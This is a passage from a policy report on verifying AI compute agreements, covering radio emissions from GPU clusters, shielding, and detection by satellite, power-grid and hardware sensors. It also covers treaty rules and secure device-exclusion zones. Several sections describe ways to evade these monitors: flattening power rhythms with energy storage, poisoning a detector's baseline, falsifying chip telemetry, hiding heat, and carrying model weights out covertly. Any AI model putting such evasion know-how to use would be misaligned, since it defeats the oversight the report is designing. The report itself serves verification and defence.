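A cluster needs less shielding the farther it is from a telescope. An operator would need about 67 dB of shielding to protect a telescope in direct line of sight 1 km away, and about 47 dB at 10 km.

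### How the assumptions change the answer

On these assumptions, a single server 1 km away exceeds the threshold by 27 dB. Elsewhere in the same guide, ITU gives an excess of 40 dB for one compliant device at that distance, but does not show the calculation. The difference probably comes from how the noise is distributed across frequencies.

Test laboratories measure emissions in narrow slices, each 120 kilohertz wide below 1 GHz and 1 MHz wide above it, and the limit applies to each slice separately. A telescope observing the hydrogen band adds up the power across 27 MHz. A device passes the test whether it emits at the limit in one slice of that band and nothing in the rest, or at the limit in all 27, but the telescope receives 27 times as much power in the second case.

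ITU (2009) gives a formula for converting field strengths into the units of the interference thresholds. Applying it to a single spike at the CISPR limit for frequencies just below 1 GHz gives an excess over the threshold of 41 dB at 1 km, close to the guide's 40 dB. The table shows how much the result for one device can vary. Distances beyond the horizon are theoretical.

| Assumption at 1,413 MHz | Relative to the threshold at 1 km | Distance at which the noise meets the threshold |
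|---|---|---|
| ITU's curve, continuum observation | 27 dB above | 22 km |
| ITU's curve, observation of a single spectral line | 11 dB above | 3.6 km |
| ITU's curve, widely separated telescopes working together | 17 dB below | 140 m |
| One spike at the US Class A limit, continuum observation | 44 dB above | 155 km |
| Noise at the US Class A limit across the band, continuum observation | 59 dB above | 870 km |

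The ITU threshold is looser for spectral-line observations, where astronomers look at narrow channels, than for continuum observations, and looser still for widely separated telescopes. Longer observations require a tighter threshold. Ten hours of observing tightens the continuum threshold by about 6 dB, which doubles the required distance.

ITU's curve shows less noise than the CISPR limits allow. ITU warns that the CISPR values may differ from the curve by 20 dB in some cases, but the gap can be larger. Near 1 GHz, noise that filled the whole band at the Class A limit would be about 35 dB stronger than the curve. The curve may still be closer than the limits to what servers actually emit, since real devices usually approach the limit at only a few frequencies.

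Manufacturers can also lower a test reading without lowering the total noise by varying the clock's frequency slightly, which spreads a spike over several slices of the spectrum. This helps a neighbour's radio but does very little for a telescope that measures the whole band.

It is also unclear what counts as one device. Meta's 83,000 GPUs fill about 2,300 racks. If each rack counted as one device and just met the limit, the site would emit 34 dB more radio noise than a single device at the limit. If each GPU counted as one device, the difference would be 49 dB. The 10,000 devices in the worked example fall between these two counts.

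Under the least favourable assumption about noise, emissions from 10,000 devices behind 100 dB of shielding would exceed the threshold out to about 870 metres, compared with a few tens of metres in the worked example. A siting rule based on legal limits alone could therefore be far too strict or far too lax. Measurements at a few working clusters would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Noise from a whole community

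Household electronics near an observatory are scattered over a wide area, and ITU has a formula for their combined noise:

S = ½ n m ξ ln(R₂/R₁)

Here n is the number of houses per square kilometre, m is the number of devices in each house, and ξ is the power each device radiates per hertz. The community surrounds the telescope on all sides, from distance R₁ out to R₂.

The formula comes from dividing the community into thin rings of equal width. A ring twice as far away contains twice as many houses, but the noise from each is four times weaker when it reaches the telescope. The ring therefore contributes half as much. Adding up all the rings produces the logarithm, so the total depends on the ratio of the outer distance to the inner one.

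As a result, houses between 1 and 2 km away contribute as much noise as those between 10 and 20 km, although the outer band has 100 times the area. ITU concludes that a community can expand on the side away from the telescope with much less effect than on the side facing it, and recommends keeping housing out of the telescope's line of sight. The formula ignores hills and walls. For a device inside a house, ITU subtracts 10 dB.

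A cluster emits the same kind of noise, but from one place. By this formula, 10,000 servers 10 km from a telescope contribute as much noise as about 5,400 equally noisy devices spread evenly between 5 and 10 km away, and a small town could easily contain that many. So a planner deciding whether to allow a data centre near an observatory could compare it with a housing estate.

### Hills and banks of earth

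Maps are a poor guide to how much shielding hills provide. At the Penticton observatory in Canada, regulators and astronomers drove a test transmitter to sites in the surrounding mountains. At each site, they transmitted at about 408 MHz from five points a metre apart, to average out local reflections, and measured how much of the signal reached the observatory.

ITU compares the losses measured at nine sites with the predictions of two computer models. The measured losses ranged from 129 to 171 dB, and both models overestimated the loss at every site. Longley-Rice, a public model, overestimated it by 11 to 36 dB, and Predict, a commercial program, by 23 to 71 dB. An error of 36 dB means nearly 4,000 times as much power gets through as the model predicts. ITU advises measuring losses for each proposed housing development or transmitter, and the same would apply to a data centre behind a ridge.

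A bank of earth can also provide shielding. At South Africa's Karoo observatory, builders piled excavated soil into a bank beside the computer building. *Karoo Array Telescope Berm Shielding* (Pienaar, Reader and Davidson, 2017) compares a model of the bank with drone measurements between 100 and 900 MHz. The model predicts shielding of around 25 dB. The bank becomes effective once it is about ten wavelengths high, which is 30 metres at 100 MHz and 3.3 metres at 900 MHz.

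### How observatories shield their own computers

To weaken emissions by 100 dB or more, observatories use metal enclosures. A 1 GHz radio wave fades within a few thousandths of a millimetre of steel, so even a thin sheet would in theory block far more than any telescope needs. The weak points are the openings. Doors need conductive seals because a narrow slot about half a wavelength long, only 11 centimetres at 1,413 MHz, lets radio waves through easily. An ordinary metal cable through the wall can also pick up noise inside and radiate it outside.

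The control building at the Murchison observatory in Western Australia contains the computers for ASKAP, an array of 36 dishes. The building arrived as 13 steel modules, each 15 metres long (CSIRO, 2011). *The Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2014) describes two nested shields. The outer one provides more than 80 dB of shielding and encloses offices, workshops, cooling plant and electrical switchgear. The inner one adds 80 dB around the computers and other digital electronics.

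Together the shields weaken radio emissions by 160 dB, a factor of ten million billion, according to *Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2021). Beresford and Li's *Pre-compliance EMC measurements for MRO equipment* (2013) confirms that the building met its design goal of more than 160 dB at 5 GHz. Chilled water for cooling the computers enters through pipes that filter out radio signals, as Abeywickrema, Allen and colleagues describe in *Practical solutions for realising an RFI compliant building for the Australian SKA* (2013).

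Electronics outside the building need their own shielding. The Murchison Widefield Array, a low-frequency telescope on the same site, has receivers in shielded cabinets in the field. *The Murchison Widefield Array Phase III upgrade* (2026) requires the cabinets to keep emissions at least 20 dB below a US military standard from 30 MHz to 3 GHz.

Designers can also remove a source of radio noise. *The SKA Particle Array Prototype* (2020) describes a detector for cosmic-ray particles at Murchison. Its designers chose low-voltage light sensors over the usual ones, which run at over 1,000 volts and emit radio pulses. They also put the detector in a metal box and filtered its power supply. The project's power supply and control computer sat inside shielded buildings, so the testers raised the emission limits for this equipment by the amount of shielding each building provided. A regulator could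 similarly set a limit outside a data centre's walls and let the operator choose between quieter servers and better shielding.

South Africa uses both metal and terrain to shield its telescopes from computer noise. *EMC Aspects of the Square Kilometre Array in South Africa* (Reader, 2014) describes a computer building set partly underground behind a flat-topped hill, with power lines buried near the telescopes. The builders connected the steel reinforcement in the concrete and carefully designed the points where cables enter. *Building electromagnetic shielding characterisation using multicopter* (Pienaar, Otto and colleagues, 2016) proposes flying a drone with a calibrated receiver around the building to test how well it contains noise. According to SKAO's *Central Processing Facilities*, the Square Kilometre Array, a much larger telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia,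 will use this building and a new shielded one in Australia.

The closest match to an AI cluster is the bank of GPUs next to the CHIME telescope at Penticton, Canada. The GPUs combine the signals from the telescope's receivers. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (Denman, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes 256 liquid-cooled servers with 1,024 GPU chips in 26 racks. The racks stand in two 40-foot shipping containers, each with a commercially made Faraday cage inside. The cages provide about 110 dB of shielding or more, from below 1 MHz to many gigahertz.

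Electricity enters each cage through filters that pass the mains supply and block radio frequencies. The data lines run through a brass plate half a metre square. The servers receive 7.6 terabits of data per second from the telescope, so heavy shielding is compatible with heavy data traffic. Meta's site has nearly 90 times as many racks and needs far more power, coolant and fibre, so shielding a site of that size would mean sealing and testing many more openings.

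The next telescope at Penticton, CHORD, will also rely on GPUs. It will have 512 dishes, and the full array is due to enter commissioning in 2028. *Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project* (Bandura, Belostotski and colleagues, 2026) describes 125-metre cables that carry the signals from the dishes to nearby huts, where electronics digitise them. Noisy digital equipment will therefore run within 125 metres of the antennas.

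Even very good shielding is not guaranteed to block all radio emissions. *Survey and Monitoring of ASKAP's RFI Environment and Trends I* (2023) looks for interference that the Murchison observatory might be causing itself. It compares the frequencies where software discarded ASKAP's data as corrupted with the harmonics expected from the telescope's own electronics and with readings from two radio monitors on the site. At three frequencies, the telescope lost data but the monitors detected nothing. The paper marks all three for investigation as possible leaks from the observatory's own equipment.

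## What emissions reveal from outside, and rules against hiding them

A verifier outside a building wants to know whether it is a large computing facility, whether it contains AI chips, and whether those chips are training a model. Satellites can often identify a large facility, and a fast power meter may be able to detect training. Confirming that the building contains AI chips is hardest, because a hall full of them looks much like a hall of ordinary servers and can draw the same power.

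The signals also differ in range. A satellite can observe a facility from orbit and a utility can measure its demand from a substation, but the sensors that identify workloads most reliably have to be attached to the hardware.

### Satellite images and heat

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what ordinary satellite photographs reveal about data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. The images need a resolution of about 50 centimetres per pixel, which lets an analyst recognise cooling towers by their large round fans, backup generators by their rows of thin boxes, and substations by their steel frames and transformers. This equipment is more informative than the building, since a warehouse can have the same large flat roof. A building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

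One of the study's two cases is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this despite its 10-metre resolution. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also missed its promise to open by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

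The other case is Colossus, xAI's training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. In April 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Regulators could enforce some siting rules by counting equipment from above.

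Images also allow rough estimates of power. Epoch AI counts a site's cooling equipment and works out how much heat it could remove. For Colossus this gives 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of about 300 MW. The images don't show how fast the fans are turning, so the estimate is of capacity rather than actual use. Converting power into computing adds more error. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that some of Nvidia's newer hardware needs about half as much power as the H100 for the same computing. Together, these uncertainties could make the highest estimate of a site's computing about five times the lowest.

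Both sites were public knowledge before the study. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could reliably find unknown sites, because the buildings may be too generic and smaller data centres can occupy existing offices or factories. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about finding unconcealed sites as small as about 10 MW, but they consider images alongside other evidence such as power use.

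Photographs are better at tracking construction than at showing whether a finished site is running. Thermal images could help with that, because a cluster gives off heat only when it draws power. The study leaves this to future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution. A building the size of the Ajman data centre (100,000 square metres) would fill about 8,000 pixels. Distinguishing its heat from a factory's would be harder.

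Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but they list ways to defeat it. An operator could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant. Steam power plants usually release more energy as heat than they deliver as electricity, so a data centre there would add relatively little heat.

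### Electricity demand

A utility can see a new customer drawing 10 MW, but the size of the load doesn't show what the customer is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a cluster of 10,000 H100s can't be distinguished from other large users by its power signature. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power draw would identify smaller sites. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI.

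Parshall reaches a more hopeful conclusion about much smaller clusters. He considers 16 H100s, the most computing power that MIRI's draft agreement would let an owner leave unregistered. With cooling, they draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households, which rules out an ordinary home. Among commercial buildings, the clue is steady demand. A training cluster runs day and night, so its average demand is close to its peak, while a typical business uses much less electricity at night and averages about half its peak. Parshall found average demand above 90% of the peak in only 6 of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts.

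The two assessments differ mostly because they compare the cluster with different kinds of buildings. Steady demand is rare among offices and shops but common among the factories and data centres that draw 10 MW. Even among smaller buildings, steady demand only gives inspectors a reason to visit.

A utility can also look for hidden demand without reading the customer's own meter. If a meter at the top of a branch of the grid records more power than all the meters below it combined, after allowing for small losses, someone is drawing unrecorded power. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. It compared readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the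 same as his 16-chip cluster.

An operator who pays for electricity leaves no such imbalance, and can hide a cluster behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the cluster for the increase to go unnoticed.

| Hidden cluster | Average demand | US sites large enough to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kilowatts | About 235,000 |
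| 2,048 H100s | 3.3 MW | Fewer than 1,000 |
| About 20,000 H100s | 32 MW | About 50 |

Power data cannot show which of these sites has a cluster, but it can give inspectors a list of places to check. For a single cluster of 2,048 chips, Parshall's figures imply roughly 700 possible hosts. Inspectors would have to visit 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding the cluster, or about 330 visits a year for two years. This assumes they always recognise the cluster when they visit. If a training run is split among many small sites, inspectors need to find only one of them.

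These results also depend on accurate grid data. Parshall assumes that the verifier can trust this data, which is reasonable for a government checking companies at home. But a government trying to hide a cluster from other countries could alter its own utilities' records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that foreign governments might have to obtain grid data through espionage. Power generated off the grid would not appear in the data.

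### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step. They draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In the model Kimpson and colleagues used for their simulations, demand falls by about 30% of the run's peak during each exchange, so a run that peaked at 100 MW would swing by about 30 MW.

A meter on the building's supply could pick up this rhythm, although it drifts when GPUs overheat or network links slow down. In the simulations, a test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the rhythm typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore follow the frequency as it moves. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how much each frequency stands out in each piece. They then look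 for the path through these frequencies with the highest score:

V = (1/N) max [ΣL − Σ|Δk|]

N is the number of pieces. L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the chosen frequency stands out in each piece. Δk is the number of steps the path moves from one piece to the next, each a sixteenth of a cycle per second. Subtracting these steps penalises a path that jumps around. Training scores highly because it produces one strong frequency that drifts slowly, whereas inference, which means running a finished model for users, spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies.

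The method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them. It gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods when the building was mainly running inference. At that rate, one site would produce about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would need a stricter setting for continuous monitoring.

The best way to evade the method was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the evasion also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

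The method could not use ordinary electricity records. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, whereas most commercial smart meters in the United States record every 15 minutes or every hour. Kimpson and colleagues warn that they tested the method only on simulated data, and that other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false detections.

### Equipment that smooths demand

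Rapid swings of tens of megawatts in power demand cause problems for the electricity grid, so grid and data centre operators already look for ways to smooth them. Energy storage between the chips and the grid can do this by charging when the GPUs pause and discharging when they compute. The storage also weakens the rhythm that reaches an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough storage to flatten demand completely would erase that signature, but they did not simulate this case.

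The amount of energy involved is surprisingly small. If demand swings by ΔP, and the chips spend a fraction r of each cycle of length T at high power, the storage must hold

E = ΔP × r × (1 − r) × T

Smoothing a 30 MW swing in a one-second cycle, with two-thirds of the cycle at high power, would take about 1.9 kilowatt-hours of storage. An electric car's battery holds many times that. But the storage would have to be very powerful, absorbing about 20 MW during each pause and releasing about 10 MW during the computing phase, and it would have to respond in a fraction of a second.

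This undermines the finding that evasion takes much more computing, because that finding applies to an operator who changes how the model trains. An operator with suitable storage could evade detection without changing the training, and would have an innocent reason for installing the storage.

Longer interruptions are harder to smooth. Keeping demand steady while a 100 MW run stops for one minute would take about 1,700 kilowatt-hours. An outside meter might therefore still show when a large job stops and starts, but many industrial processes cause similar changes in demand.

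### Sensors at the hardware

A verifier with access to the site can avoid the smoothing problem by measuring power between the storage and the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used their probe to record a single GPU running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

They then tried to disguise training as inference. With disguises it had not seen before, the detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small model updates with large amounts of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra test for a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

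Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training. Their detector relies heavily on the amount of memory in use, the activity of the chip's AI circuits and its power draw to distinguish AI from other work. A verifier outside the building can see only the equipment's combined power draw, which helps explain why it is so hard to tell from a distance whether a site has AI chips. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

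### Monitoring radio noise

The idea of monitoring a computer's radio emissions to enforce an AI agreement dates from at least 2021. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed it for machines such as military drones. Inspectors would first check that a drone complied with the rules, then attach a sensor trained to recognize the normal pattern of its emissions. They would return if the pattern changed. The sensor would not need access to the drone's code, which would help protect military secrets.

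Mittelsteadt described the sensor as theoretical. A similar method had detected malicious software more than 99% of the time in research funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But he warned that emissions change as circuits age, that power lines or radar jamming could disturb the readings, and that AI models might produce more varied emissions than ordinary software. He thought it unlikely that anyone could use the emissions to work out which algorithms a complex system was running, or whether it contained AI.

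Research on AI chips has since tested the same principle with electric current instead of radio noise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a GPU doing permitted work and built a detector that flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. In a separate test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training within permitted inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

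Some of Mittelsteadt's concerns proved justified. When Kimpson used only a few minutes of one day's recording as the baseline, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. The baseline can also be sabotaged. The alarm threshold was set using 340 periods of permitted work. Adding 18 periods of training to them stopped the detector from catching one form of hidden training, without causing any false alarms that might have alerted the verifier. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the detector with training disguised as permitted work. Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, so the results may not carry over to a large cluster.

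Other research on GPU emissions has mostly looked at how attackers might steal information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, or to reconstruct users' text. One from 2026 describes its method as long-range. But to help a verifier outside the fence, a radio method would have to work through walls while thousands of GPUs emit at once. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this at a working cluster.

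The pattern of AI work is hard to pick up from a distance because most of it lies at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, where radio waves are at least 15 kilometres long and cables inside a building make very poor antennas. The pattern could still affect the strength of a server's higher-frequency noise, which travels farther. A sensitive receiver might therefore detect an unshielded cluster from far away without revealing what the cluster was doing.

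Regulators sometimes trace radio noise to a particular computer. In November 2017, T-Mobile complained to the FCC about interference with its 700 MHz mobile network in New York. According to an FCC letter quoted by Fierce Network, agents used direction-finding equipment to trace the signals to a home in Brooklyn. The source was an Antminer S5, a bitcoin-mining machine, and the interference stopped when it was off.

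The FCC wrote to the resident in February 2018, citing its power to order interfering devices switched off, as SiliconANGLE (2018) reports. The FCC stressed that its finding applied only to this particular Antminer S5, according to Inside Global Tech (2018).

The case shows that investigators can find a single computer by its radio noise when the noise is unusually strong and someone complains. But the signals led the agents only to an address, where the resident identified the machine as a bitcoin miner. The regulator would have no reason to look for a cluster that didn't disturb its neighbours.

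### Treaty rules against concealment

Cold War arms control offers a precedent for banning concealment. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons with "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other sensors that could be used without entering the other country. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited each side from interfering with these systems or deliberately hiding things from them, but it did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

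START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, went further. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The treaty required each side to broadcast its telemetry and, with limited exceptions, banned encrypting or jamming it. The other side could then record the signals and learn about the missile.

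Both treaties have since ended, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that similar commitments could support satellite monitoring of AI. The treaties' rules on satellites would apply fairly well to AI facilities. An agreement could forbid operators from camouflaging cooling equipment or secretly piping heat into a lake.

A rule against hiding emissions would still need an exception for normal building practice. The Federation of American Scientists points out that data centres in hot countries may keep their substations indoors to control the temperature, and that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. The 1972 treaty could refer to existing practices at missile sites, but data centre design is changing quickly, so negotiators would have to list acceptable designs and update the list often.

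The telemetry rule is a much weaker precedent for radio noise. Missile engineers needed the telemetry, so a ban on encryption let them keep using it while the other side listened. Nobody needs the noise from a server, so its owner loses nothing by suppressing it and may have good reasons to, such as meeting legal emission limits, protecting a nearby telescope or preventing theft of the AI model. A ban on shielding would make some data centres less secure, and the signal it preserved might not reveal much.

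The signals also carry different kinds of information. Telemetry consists of measurements that the missile's designers chose to record, and they know what each one means. A data centre's radio noise mixes emissions from thousands of machines, and even the operator might be unable to interpret it.

The power and temperature readings that chips already produce resemble missile telemetry more closely. An agreement could require operators to share these readings unencrypted with the verifier. Operators can falsify them, so the verifier would also need an independent check. A power meter outside the operator's control could show whether the reported power figures add up to the building's demand.

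### What a duty not to hide emissions could cover

The case for such a duty is strongest for total electricity demand. A building's monthly power use reveals little about the model inside, so operators would have few security reasons to hide it. The rule could require large users to report private generators and any computing equipment that draws power through another customer's meter. Banning private generation would be impractical because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it normal. Parshall points out that US power plants already report their generation every month, so a reporting rule could build on an existing system.

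A ban on smoothing equipment would be a mistake, because the grid benefits from it. At a declared cluster, the agreement could instead let the verifier install a meter between the chips and the energy storage. At an undeclared site, the verifier would have to rely on the site's total power demand.

The agreement could allow radio shielding but require owners to register it, explain its purpose and admit inspectors on request. Unregistered shielding would then be a violation in itself. The requirement could apply only above a certain power rating, like South Africa's permit rule near its telescopes, so that small electronics laboratories and hospitals with shielded scanner rooms would not have to register.

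## Areas where unapproved devices are banned

A device exclusion area around a declared cluster keeps out devices that could receive a covert transmission, such as a phone in a technician's pocket. It also makes it harder to carry data out by hand, which can be much faster than sending it over a weak radio link. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and 70 billion of them take up about 70 gigabytes at one byte each. A fingernail-sized memory card could hold them all. MIRI calculates that a covert link running at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years to send them.

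### Secure government rooms

American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms or buildings that meet a standard called ICD 705. The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). An accrediting official approves each facility and decides which devices people may bring inside.

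The ideal check at the door is a cleared employee who recognises everyone who comes in. Where nobody can watch the entrance continuously, an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system must admit no more than one in 10,000 unauthorised people and turn away no more than one in 1,000 authorised people.

The rules sort portable devices by what they can do. For facilities inside the United States, they work as follows.

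| Risk | Capability | Examples | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cannot record or transmit | Calculators, receive-only radios and pagers | The official may admit them as they are |
| Medium | Can record or transmit, but staff can physically disable the feature | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets | Only after staff have reduced the risk to low |
| High | Can record or transmit, and is difficult or impossible to make safe | Smartphones, cameras, anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Only government or contractor devices on official business, after staff have reduced the risk to low |

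Employees leave their own smartphones outside, usually in a locker by the door. An agency that admits any medium- or high-risk devices must keep a list of them, with the permitted use of each, and train their users every year. Users also sign an agreement that lets the government seize a device and take it apart, without paying for any damage.

Detectors for phones and other transmitters are optional, and they can only find a device while it is transmitting. A phone in flight mode can still record, and a memory card gives off no radio signal, so guards would have to search bags and pockets to find either.

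Similar rules apply to telecommunications cables. As far as possible, they must all enter through a single opening where staff can see them, and staff must account for what each one does. Staff remove unused wires or strip, bind and ground them, and they disconnect and cap unused optical fibres. An AI agreement could adopt these rules almost unchanged, because network taps are only useful if the verifier knows about every cable.

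Contractors that break the rules risk fines and the loss of their accreditation, and with it their government contracts, according to Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025). Building a compliant area costs several times as much as ordinary office space, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). American companies still operate more than 10,000 secure areas of various kinds, so private businesses can work under restrictions like these.

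Sources disagree about how much radio shielding the standard now requires. Stolley and colleagues describe a 2025 update that requires shielding in a SCIF's walls, ceilings and doors. But *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the 2021 version still applies and that a revision is coming. It adds that in May 2026 the government dropped a requirement for plans showing how facilities would comply. Universal shielding therefore does not seem to be required yet, though it probably will be.

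### Medical devices

People cannot leave some medical devices, such as pacemakers, in a locker as they would a phone. Many hearing aids and glucose monitors now contain Bluetooth radios, so they are technically similar to the devices the rules are meant to exclude. Bluetooth can carry hundreds of kilobits per second over a few metres, whereas MIRI would tolerate covert links of only a few kilobits per second at a monitored cluster.

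American sites have different rules for medical devices. Sandia National Laboratories' *Medically Necessary Devices* bars from its restricted areas any device that can record or transmit, unless someone can disable that function. A doctor or other licensed practitioner must decide that the device is necessary, which rules out heart monitors worn for fitness. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MedPED Overview* (2025) requires a security evaluation before a device is approved, and an employee whose device lacks approval must work somewhere else. In the US Air Force, Air Combat Command (2021) let local security officials approve Bluetooth breast pumps.

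ODNI oversees US intelligence agencies, and its directive *Electronic Medical Devices* commits them to "maximum accessibility" for people who use such devices. However, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that ODNI had given agencies only limited guidance on how to evaluate the devices. It also found that differences between facilities, and between agencies' approvals, made access harder.

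An AI agreement would need to settle how to handle medical devices before the first inspection. Otherwise, one side could use a medical exception to bring in a radio, or use a security objection to keep out an inspector who wears a hearing aid. Both sides could test the most common device models in advance and agree on how to disable their radios.

### Using distance instead of shielding

TEMPEST is the American code name for rules against eavesdropping on the stray signals from electronic equipment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security*, the head of each agency decides which precautions are necessary, based on the risk. The limits on emissions are secret, but the outline of NATO's version, which has three levels of equipment, is public. Level A is for places where an eavesdropper could get within about 1 metre, Level B within about 20 metres and Level C within about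 100 metres.

The levels reflect how signals weaken with distance. In open space, a signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 metres than at 1 metre, and 40 dB weaker at 100 metres. If the secret limits follow this pattern, equipment in the middle of a large guarded site could emit 10,000 times as much power as equipment next to a public corridor, for the same protection.

Distance protects equipment only if someone can keep eavesdroppers out of the surrounding area. American TEMPEST rules use the term "inspectable space" for the area around equipment where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the authorities have the legal right to find and remove a listening device. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center deleted the term from its SCIF checklist in 2012 at the request of a TEMPEST advisory group. Its rules on sound still allow distance to replace soundproofing if a fence or protective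 zone keeps people too far away to overhear.

A company protecting its model from spies could cheaply ban unapproved devices from the area around its data centre, since large data centres often stand on large plots. But that land would not protect a verifier who suspects the company itself, because the company could put a receiver in a shed just inside its own fence. The distance would help the verifier only if inspectors could search the grounds as well as the building.

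The search would also need to cover adjacent rooms. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary computer memory sent 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. A purpose-built transmitter could reach much farther, so banning receivers from the site would not be enough without some shielding.

### Observatory grounds

Observatories ban devices because they emit radio interference, not because they might record information. According to the ITU, interference from an observatory's own grounds usually comes from computers, monitors, industrial equipment and things that visitors bring. Staff therefore set stricter rules closer to the antennas and teach these rules to employees and visitors.

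The Square Kilometre Array's site in South Africa has four zones with different levels of control. Zone 0 is the area immediately around each dish, where staff ban devices designed to transmit radio signals because a strong signal could damage the receivers. Zones 1 and 2 cover the inner and outer parts of the telescope's core, and Zone 3 covers the outlying dishes. Anyone who wants to use electrical equipment on the site must submit a plan with evidence of the equipment's emissions, which determine the zones where it is allowed.

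Officials at a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) check whether a device can record or transmit, while a radio observatory measures the radio noise it emits. A calculator that emits a lot of noise could therefore pass at a SCIF, and a voice recorder that emits none could pass at an observatory. A verifier at an AI cluster would need the SCIF test, because a hidden receiver may emit almost nothing.

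Observatories make an exception for construction machinery, which cannot be made radio-quiet, and schedule the work around the telescope's observations. At a cluster, the verifier could similarly let contractors bring unapproved tools into a hall while it is switched off, then inspect the hall before it restarts.

The Square Kilometre Array lifts all its radio restrictions when safety is at stake, and a data centre would likewise have to admit firefighters with their radios in an emergency. An operator could exploit this exception by staging an alarm, so the verifier's cameras would need to keep recording throughout, and inspectors would need to search the area afterwards.

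Even well-equipped observatories struggle to find a stray device once it is inside. Their monitoring stations, mounted on towers or vehicles, are much less sensitive than the telescope, which picks up more interference but is poor at locating its source. Inside a data hall, the noise from thousands of servers could hide a weak transmitter, so phone detectors would probably work better at the entrance.

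An observatory has the most control over land it owns. In 2025, Green Bank Observatory began to allow some Wi-Fi in the surrounding community but kept it out of its own offices, cafeteria and staff housing (Green Bank Observatory, *WiFi in the “Quiet Zone” FAQs*, 2025). The observatory has a strong reason to enforce that ban because interference would spoil its own data.

### What standards for AI data centres require

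Basic security standards for AI concentrate on who may enter a facility. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for badges, biometric checks, guards and surveillance. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified facilities, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on stray signals.

The most demanding proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft of a voluntary standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services. The draft is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. It is intended to enable leading AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

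The draft adapts ICD 705 to AI. It puts all computers with network access to protected models or secrets inside "Red Zones", which have these restrictions:

- All equipment must use cables, with no wireless devices, which rules out ordinary phones.
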